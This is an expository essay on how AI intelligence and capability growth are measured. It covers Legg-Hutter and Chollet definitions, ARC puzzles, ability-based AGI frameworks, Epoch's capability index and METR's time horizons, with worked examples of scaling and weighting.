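Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could reorder agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be large even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They described an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a different machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also showed that any behavior a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, ranks close to the top on some machine.

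Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, but nobody has found a criterion that singles out a natural machine. If we require that a standard machine can simulate it with a short program, we still have to choose the standard machine.

Even if researchers agreed on a reference machine, an agent's universal intelligence score couldn't grow exponentially for long. The score lies between 0 and 1, so it has a maximum, as a multiple-choice test score does. An agent at 0.2 could double its score twice but not three times.

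### Skill per unit of experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) distinguished intelligence from skill. A program can play chess well because its programmers built in a lot of chess knowledge, or because it practiced on millions of games. As ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, explains, developers with unlimited data can "buy" skill in this way, which hides how well a system copes with something new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some details, the formula is

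intelligence = average over tasks of [value × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)].

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is how much the final test differs from what the system practiced. The value of each task is a weight the evaluator chooses.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, and the difficulty is the same for both, but one needs half as much prior knowledge and experience. By this formula, that system is twice as intelligent. So Chollet's definition, unlike most, gives "twice as intelligent" a meaning, at least for a chosen set of tasks. Nobody can compute the quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them with the same theory of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter used.

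Efficiency may not be what people mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter had argued that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. This is a weaker objection to Chollet than it seems, because his formula counts information, not brain size, and Legg and Hutter's own measure rewards agents that learn from little data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper, doubts that efficient learning captures the whole intuitive notion of intelligence but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence.

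### The ARC tests

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, where an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic knowledge, close to what people are born with.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, between two and ten people attempted each task, and the results showed that people without training can solve all of them. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small video games. Players must explore each game, plan ahead and sometimes work out the goal for themselves (ARC Prize, 2026). The games used for scoring are secret, so models can't memorize them.

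The table's score for o3 comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and the first results on the games come from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The November 2026 scores come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
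| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | best contest entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | frontier models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

These gains are hard to dismiss because Chollet's foundation chose tasks that people found easy and machines found hard, and kept test items secret. Within 18 months, a model solved nearly all the grid puzzles. The foundation also credits the tests with pinpointing the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and then with demonstrating "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its own attempt (ARC Prize, 2025).

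But a score on the grid puzzles is the percentage of tasks solved, while Chollet's definition is about efficiency. If one system scores 95 percent after practicing on a thousand grid puzzles and another does so after ten million, the benchmark ranks them as equal, but by Chollet's formula the first is far more intelligent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency, but a cheap system may still have needed enormous amounts of training data. ARC Prize defines AGI as matching the learning efficiency of humans, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 95.8 percent can't show whether it does that. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition because its games also reward efficient exploration, but playing a game efficiently doesn't show how much a model had learned before it started.

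As with FrontierMath's hardest problems, scores also rose quickly partly because the designers chose tasks that models at the time failed. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months. That is at least six doublings, but a score of 70 percent can't double again because the maximum is 100 percent.

GPT-6.2 Astra's two results on the games differ by 30 percentage points because the setup, the software that connects a model to a task, was different. On the standard setup, the model trailed Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who wants to measure a system's intelligence therefore has to decide whether the setup is part of the system.

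### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, it uses ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Each ability is worth 10 percent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

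| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

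O'Neill and colleagues quote these same totals next to their projection of 5,000-fold growth. The separate scores are more informative. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, the kind of uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues call "jagged". The framework tests memory storage by checking, for example, whether a system can recall a story or keep following a user's corrections over time.

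More than a year later, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used scores from this original table. Two scores alone fit almost any growth curve. When the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are plotted by release date, a straight line through them reaches 100 in early 2029, and an exponential curve does so in mid-2027.

The framework also can't measure progress beyond its human standard. GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 for mathematics. AI systems have since constructed a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, which Genewein and colleagues list among recent achievements, but the mathematics score can't go any higher.

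*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2024), one of two frameworks from Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform and how general they are. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The paper classed ChatGPT as "Emerging" AGI, one level below Competent.

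The newer attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, attention and social cognition. Evaluators would test a system on many unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, and report the percentage of those adults the system outperforms. The result would be a profile of ten percentages, with no overall score.

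Burnell and colleagues have so far shown profiles only for hypothetical systems, because good tests for several of the faculties don't exist. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google DeepMind was offering $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties that most needed them.

Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a model looks up a historical date online, the question tests its search skills rather than its memory. Their partial solution is to give the human participants the same tools.

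### How weights change the ranking

Both lists have ten entries and draw on research into the human mind, but they treat speed differently. It is worth a tenth of the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of the faculties and recommend measuring it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight, so a chatbot that scored 57 on the cognitive half and zero on the sensorimotor half would get 28.5 overall.

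Different weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A scores 90 for reasoning and 20 for memory, while system B scores 60 for both.

| Weight on reasoning | Weight on memory | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55 | 60 | B |
| 70% | 30% | 69 | 60 | A |

The two systems tie when reasoning has a weight of about 57 percent. Their ranking can change with the weights even if the systems stay the same, and no further testing would show which weights are correct. A company that wants a system to check proofs might prefer A, and one that wants an assistant to remember its customers might prefer B.

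GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, so no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead. But the size of the improvement depends on the weights. If general knowledge and memory retrieval count double, GPT-4 scores 32.5 percent and GPT-5 scores 58.3 percent, a 1.8-fold increase. If reasoning and auditory processing count double instead, GPT-5 still scores 58.3 percent but GPT-4 drops to 22.5 percent, so the increase is 2.6-fold. The score would not grow at all if only speed counted, and it would grow infinitely if only reasoning counted, because GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning.

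*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of AGI, makes a similar criticism of tests based on human psychology. The theory supplies the list of abilities, but the evaluators still choose the weights and how to combine the scores. Legg and Hutter's formula also has weights, which depend on the reference machine, and Chollet's includes a subjective value for each task. Burnell and colleagues avoid an overall score, but they must still combine results from several tasks into a score for each faculty. Their profiles also leave systems like A and B unranked, as Kelly's point about the many dimensions of intelligence implies. Weights matter less when systems that are better at one thing tend to be better at the rest.

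### Good enough for a purpose

A definition of intelligence can be useful without capturing the essence of intelligence. Chollet argues this for his own definition, which he offers as a useful guide for research and not as the only correct one. Many useful categories have debatable boundaries. A school can decide who needs extra help with reading without a complete theory of literacy, as long as its test identifies most of the children who would benefit.

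By that standard, several of these attempts succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues' framework identified long-term memory as a specific weakness that developers could work on. ARC showed that models with impressive exam results couldn't solve puzzles that untrained people could, and later showed when that changed. Genewein and colleagues wanted to discuss what might happen after AGI, so they needed only a rough distinction between a system at the level of a median person and one that outperforms large groups of experts.

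Legg and Hutter take nearly the opposite view, that a definition should be as general and exact as possible even if nobody can apply it fully. They compare intelligence with randomness. Statisticians test whether a sequence is random by looking for many kinds of pattern, but someone could design a patterned sequence that passes every test, so passing can't be the definition of randomness. Similarly, if a score on ARC were the definition of intelligence, training a model on grid puzzles would make it more intelligent by definition. A practical test can be good enough for a purpose, but only while people remember that it doesn't define intelligence.

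How good a definition of intelligence needs to be also depends on its purpose, and measuring growth is unusually demanding. Researchers can find a missing ability with a test that capable systems pass and incapable ones fail. But they need a ratio scale to say that intelligence doubles every year, and a list of abilities with reasonable weights doesn't provide one.

Ord explains that recent models of AI systems that improve AI research often track how efficiently the systems use computing power, to avoid the "extremely thorny issues" of measuring intelligence. Doubling that efficiency lets the same hardware do twice as much work. But Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the supply of labor, rather than what happens when the systems become more intelligent.

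### What a threshold could show

If everyone agreed that AGI means outperforming the median adult on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, test results would show when a system first did so. That date alone couldn't show whether progress had been linear, exponential or S-shaped, because all three curves can cross the threshold on the same day.

The date would also depend on whichever faculty was last to pass the human median. If that were memory, the other nine might have done so years earlier, and one improvement in memory could suddenly turn a system into an AGI. Further progress in reasoning wouldn't bring the date closer unless it also improved memory.

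Adding more thresholds, as *Levels of AGI* does, gives more dates but doesn't measure how far apart the thresholds are. If human ability follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile (Expert) is 1.28 standard deviations above the median (Competent), and the 99th (Virtuoso) is another 1.04 above that. A system that improved by one standard deviation a year would take about 15 months to go from Competent to Expert and 12 and a half to go from Expert to Virtuoso, so someone who had only the dates might conclude that progress was accelerating.

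## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Changing the weights given to benchmarks can reverse the ranking of two AI systems only if each system beats the other on at least one benchmark. But language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others too. A model that beats another at science questions will probably also beat it at mathematics and programming. This correlation lets researchers combine many benchmarks into one score.

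### The general factor in people and models

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same regularity in people. Pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others and to be better at telling musical notes apart. He proposed that performance on any mental test depends on a general factor, which he called g, and on an ability specific to that test.

Moderate correlations are enough to produce a strong general factor. If every pair among ten tests has a correlation of 0.6, the best single summary of the ten scores captures 64 percent of the variation between test-takers. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would capture only 10 percent.

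Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, checked how well one number per model explains the results of 179 language models on 38 benchmarks. That number explained an average of 71 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Some of the exceptions depended on the model's developer. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on that test. Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was general capability, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

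The number of factors also depends on the tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to explain most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles content that is harmful only in some contexts.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a common factor can appear even if no general ability exists. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, which is 60 percent of what each one measures, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.6. Ten such tests would produce the strong general factor described above, even though the skills are unrelated.

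Another reason language models improve at everything together is that developers keep making them bigger and training them on more data. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, a study of models released over several years could find a strong common factor even if the skills were barely correlated among models of the same generation.

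### Epoch's formula, term by term

Ho and colleagues adapt item response theory by treating each benchmark as if it were one long question. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. σ is the logistic S-curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent.

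The slope α controls how quickly the score rises as capability increases. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them over a small range of capability, so α is large. A benchmark with questions ranging from primary-school to university level has a smaller α.

Researchers use the formula in reverse to place a model on the capability scale. If s is the score as a fraction, then C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α. On a benchmark with α = 1, a model that scores 88 percent is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. A model that scores 27 percent is about 1 unit below it, because ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1. The two models are about 3 units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them only about 1.5 units apart.

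The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is 66 percent higher than GPT-4's 1.60.

Epoch AI applies the method to continuously updated data in its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale GPT-4 scores 126, so GPT-5's score is only 19 percent higher. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the ECI is at best an interval scale, which has an arbitrary zero point.

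### Linking benchmarks past their ceilings

Suppose an old model gets half of an easy benchmark right, and a new model gets half of a hard one right. The old model scores close to zero on the hard benchmark and the new model scores close to 100 percent on the easy one, so neither benchmark can measure the gap between them. A third model, released between them, scores 95 percent on the easy benchmark and 5 percent on the hard one. If both benchmarks have α = 1, this model is 2.9 units above the easy benchmark and 2.9 units below the hard one. The new model is therefore 5.9 units ahead of the old one.

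The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had α = 2, the model in the middle would be only 1.5 units below it, and the total distance would shrink to 4.4. Finding the right slope takes at least two linking models. If the easy benchmark puts them 1 unit apart and their values of ln(s / (1 − s)) on the hard benchmark differ by 2, the hard benchmark's slope must be 2.

Researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark if a chain of overlapping benchmarks connects them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusted these and the slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They did not give it release dates or training compute, so any trend over time had to come from the scores.

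The links between benchmarks are weakest for the newest and hardest ones, which matter most for estimating the current pace of progress. Few models do well on these benchmarks, and it is hard to tell from low scores how much more capable a model would have to be to reach 50 percent. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests.

Perfect scores cause the opposite problem, because the formula puts a model that scores 100 percent infinitely far above the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers may therefore replace 100 percent with a slightly lower score, and the choice of replacement can matter a lot. On a benchmark with α = 1, a score of 99 percent puts a model 4.6 units above the difficulty, while 99.9 percent puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) reports this weakness of the current index in the title of a November post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI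 is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

METR also has trouble measuring the strongest models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assess public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, using time horizons and a modeled measure called the MCI. They conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

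### A straight line that got steeper

The ECI of the best models has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. The table shows some of the models that set records.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
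|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 to 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 159 | 156 to 161 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |

Recent models' scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, or two to three months of progress at the current rate. That is small enough to see a trend over two years, but too large to say much about any single release.

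In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extending that trend from GPT-5 at 14 points a year gives about 168. They add that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but that Fable's score is only one data point.

Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, adopting a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for each model, along with their probabilities. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this makes it possible to compare models directly. By this method, GPT-6 Astra has a 99 percent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

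"More capable" here means scoring higher on the index. On a separate index for software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A software company that relied on the 99 percent figure could therefore pick the wrong model.

A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

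### The same line as an exponential

A straight line on the ECI, like a straight line of Elo ratings, is not evidence against exponential improvement. In the units of the 2025 paper, the best models gained about 0.55 a year. On WinoGrande, where the slope is 1, that gain multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.55, or 1.73, each year, so the odds double about every 15 months. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, the odds would grow ninefold a year and double in less than four months.

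The steady gains in the index therefore mean that the odds of success grow exponentially, at a different rate on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon also rises roughly in proportion to the index, so the same progress can appear linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon.

Training compute has a similar relationship with the index. Ho and colleagues used the formula C = k·ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average estimate was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units.

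If compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.27 units annually. Better algorithms and data add another 0.30, for a total of 0.57, close to the observed 0.55. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the contribution from algorithms and data is whatever compute doesn't explain. The split between that contribution and compute's is also uncertain. The central estimate is that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, but estimates from different Llama generations range from no improvement to 50-fold.

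### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of improvement had changed. They found that it rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they required before reporting an acceleration. They had good reason to be cautious, because in simulated data with steady progress their method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

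Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, was a more thorough test. It compared a single straight line with seven other growth curves on four measures. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeated this as more data came in.

| Measure | What it covers | Faster pace from 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | many benchmarks | Yes |
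| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | mostly software tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | competition and research-level problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | unusual machine-learning problems | No |

On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. The speed-up means a faster linear pace on the ECI, but exponential growth with a shorter doubling time on the time horizon, which the study measured in logarithms.

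More frequent releases can make progress look faster, especially if a developer splits one large improvement into several small ones. To check for this, Epoch AI reran the analysis with daily values filled in between releases, and again with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress on this benchmark didn't speed up because developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in pace.

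The first three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming. Developers have prioritized these subjects, partly because software can check the answers automatically, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Acceleration in these measures is therefore weaker evidence of acceleration in, say, legal advice or nursing.

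### The assumed curve sets the spacing

Researchers who fit the formula must choose an S-curve before they can measure any distance. Suppose three successive models score 50, 88 and 99 percent on the same benchmark. The table shows the capability gains these scores imply under three possible curves. Each curve has its own unit, so gains can be compared only within a row.

| Assumed curve | Gain from 50% to 88% | Gain from 88% to 99% | Apparent pace |
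|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the ECI | 1.99 | 2.60 | speeding up |
| Cumulative bell curve | 1.17 | 1.15 | almost steady |
| Lopsided S-curve, 1 − exp(−e^x) | 1.12 | 0.78 | slowing down |

This example exaggerates the problem because it relies on one benchmark and includes a score near the ceiling. With many overlapping benchmarks, a strong model will usually have some scores in the middle range, where the choice of curve matters less. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape as compute increases and over time. Another reasonable curve would probably shift individual models' positions on the index without changing the overall pattern much.

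The assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape, and differ only in position and slope, is harder to defend. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, researchers could stretch any part of the capability scale and adjust the curves to match without changing the predicted scores. The scores would then determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. The method can measure those distances only because it assumes a shared shape.

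Real benchmarks differ in how scores rise with capability. In the basic formula with α = 1, a model that guesses randomly on a four-option test is rated only 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can reach, as they did on FrontierMath. Epoch AI corrected for guessing and for score ceilings in its WeirdML index, which shows that designers can fix some of these problems if they know the scores that mark a benchmark's floor and ceiling.

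### Few scores and changing tests

The index also has little data for what it is meant to measure. A good test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each tried by thousands of people. The ECI covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. In the 2025 paper, 179 models and 38 benchmarks could have produced 6,802 scores, but only 19 percent were available.

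Using a benchmark's average score also throws away information. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, which Ho and colleagues reduce to one number per model. They point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

Results for individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks don't publish them. Researchers have started to use these results where they can. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* is a method for finding which capabilities each question in a benchmark measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) applies item response theory to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

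A more serious objection to the apparent acceleration is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many benchmarks released since 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the tasks reasoning models do best, so the index may no longer measure the same thing.

Suppose models gain 3 units a year in reasoning and 1 unit a year in everything else, and neither rate changes. An index that gives the two equal weight rises by 2 units a year. If new benchmarks then raise the weight of reasoning to 90 percent, the index rises by 2.8 units a year. Progress would seem to have sped up by 40 percent, though no skill was improving faster.

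The slopes fit this explanation. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, so they separate models more sharply. Tests that focus on a fast-improving skill would be expected to have steeper slopes, because scores on them climb from low to high while scores on broader tests barely move. But the slopes could also be steeper because the questions on newer tests are closer together in difficulty, in which case the formula should handle them correctly.

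Epoch AI's best defense is that the acceleration also appears in its mathematics index and in METR's time horizon. The mathematics index covers a single subject, so a shift from general knowledge to reasoning can't easily explain the result there. However, that index also joins an old test to newer ones. Its oldest part, MATH Level 5, dates from 2021, while the competition problems and FrontierMath entered the data in December 2024 and February 2025, just after reasoning models arrived. METR's tasks also come from several collections, with short tasks in one and longer tasks in another, so the time horizon could have a similar fault. Because all three measures may be wrong for the same reason, their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration.

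WeirdML V2 is the only one of the four measures that shows no acceleration. It is a single benchmark throughout, so a changing mix of tests can't distort its trend. We would expect this result if changing tests had caused the acceleration in the other three measures, but we would expect it equally if Epoch AI is right that reinforcement learning has neglected tasks of this kind.

A fixed set of new questions could help settle this. Researchers would need to choose questions across many subjects and a wide range of difficulty before seeing any results, then give the whole set to models from before and after September 2024. If the later models still improved faster from one release to the next, a change in the tests couldn't be the reason, though the size of the acceleration would still depend on the curve used to turn scores into capability.

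## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which a model would succeed half the time. Epoch AI had to invent a unit for its index, but METR uses an existing one. Hours form a ratio scale, so a time horizon can double in the ordinary sense.

Kwa and colleagues also wanted a measure that would stay useful as models improved. No ordinary benchmark could compare GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the reasoning model o1. Human working time has no maximum, so METR can add longer tasks and keep the same unit, as long as it can still find and pay people to do them.

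### Timing people and testing models

The original set had 170 tasks from three collections: 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
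| 9 minutes | find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on graphics chips |

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same software environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. The research problems were an exception, since people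 had about eight hours for each and a model passed if it matched their average score.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models did worse on tasks that took people longer. The logarithm of the time people took explained 83 percent of the variation in the tasks' average success rates.

Kwa and colleagues next fitted an S-curve to each model's results:

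P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of h as the model's capability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. But Epoch AI has to infer a benchmark's difficulty from the scores, while METR can measure a task's length by timing people.

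When t equals h, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which it gives 80 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. Cutting a task to a quarter of its length therefore raised the model's odds of success from 1:1 to about 4:1. On the same curve, its odds of completing a four-hour task would be about 1:4, or a 20 percent chance.

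The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. According to METR, models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR wants long tasks to be things like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately.

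### From seven months to under four

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249. The 80 percent horizons were about a fifth as long but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table compares doubling times on the original and expanded sets of tasks, with growth per year calculated from the doubling time.

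| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3× |
| Original | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Original | since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Starting the line later gives faster growth on both sets of tasks. This is consistent with acceleration, but a few unusual models can also change the slope more easily when the series is short. The choice of tasks also affects the result. The doubling time fell by a fifth between the second and third rows, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, so the line through them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because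 it had no strict rule for choosing them.

METR also changed the software that connects a model to the tasks. On the original tasks, the new software cut GPT-4o's horizon from 9 minutes to 6 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes were within the margins of error, and METR attributes only a small part of the overall revision to them.

The longest tasks were the weakest part of the new set. METR had increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. In January, Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model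 could already do nearly everything in the set. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

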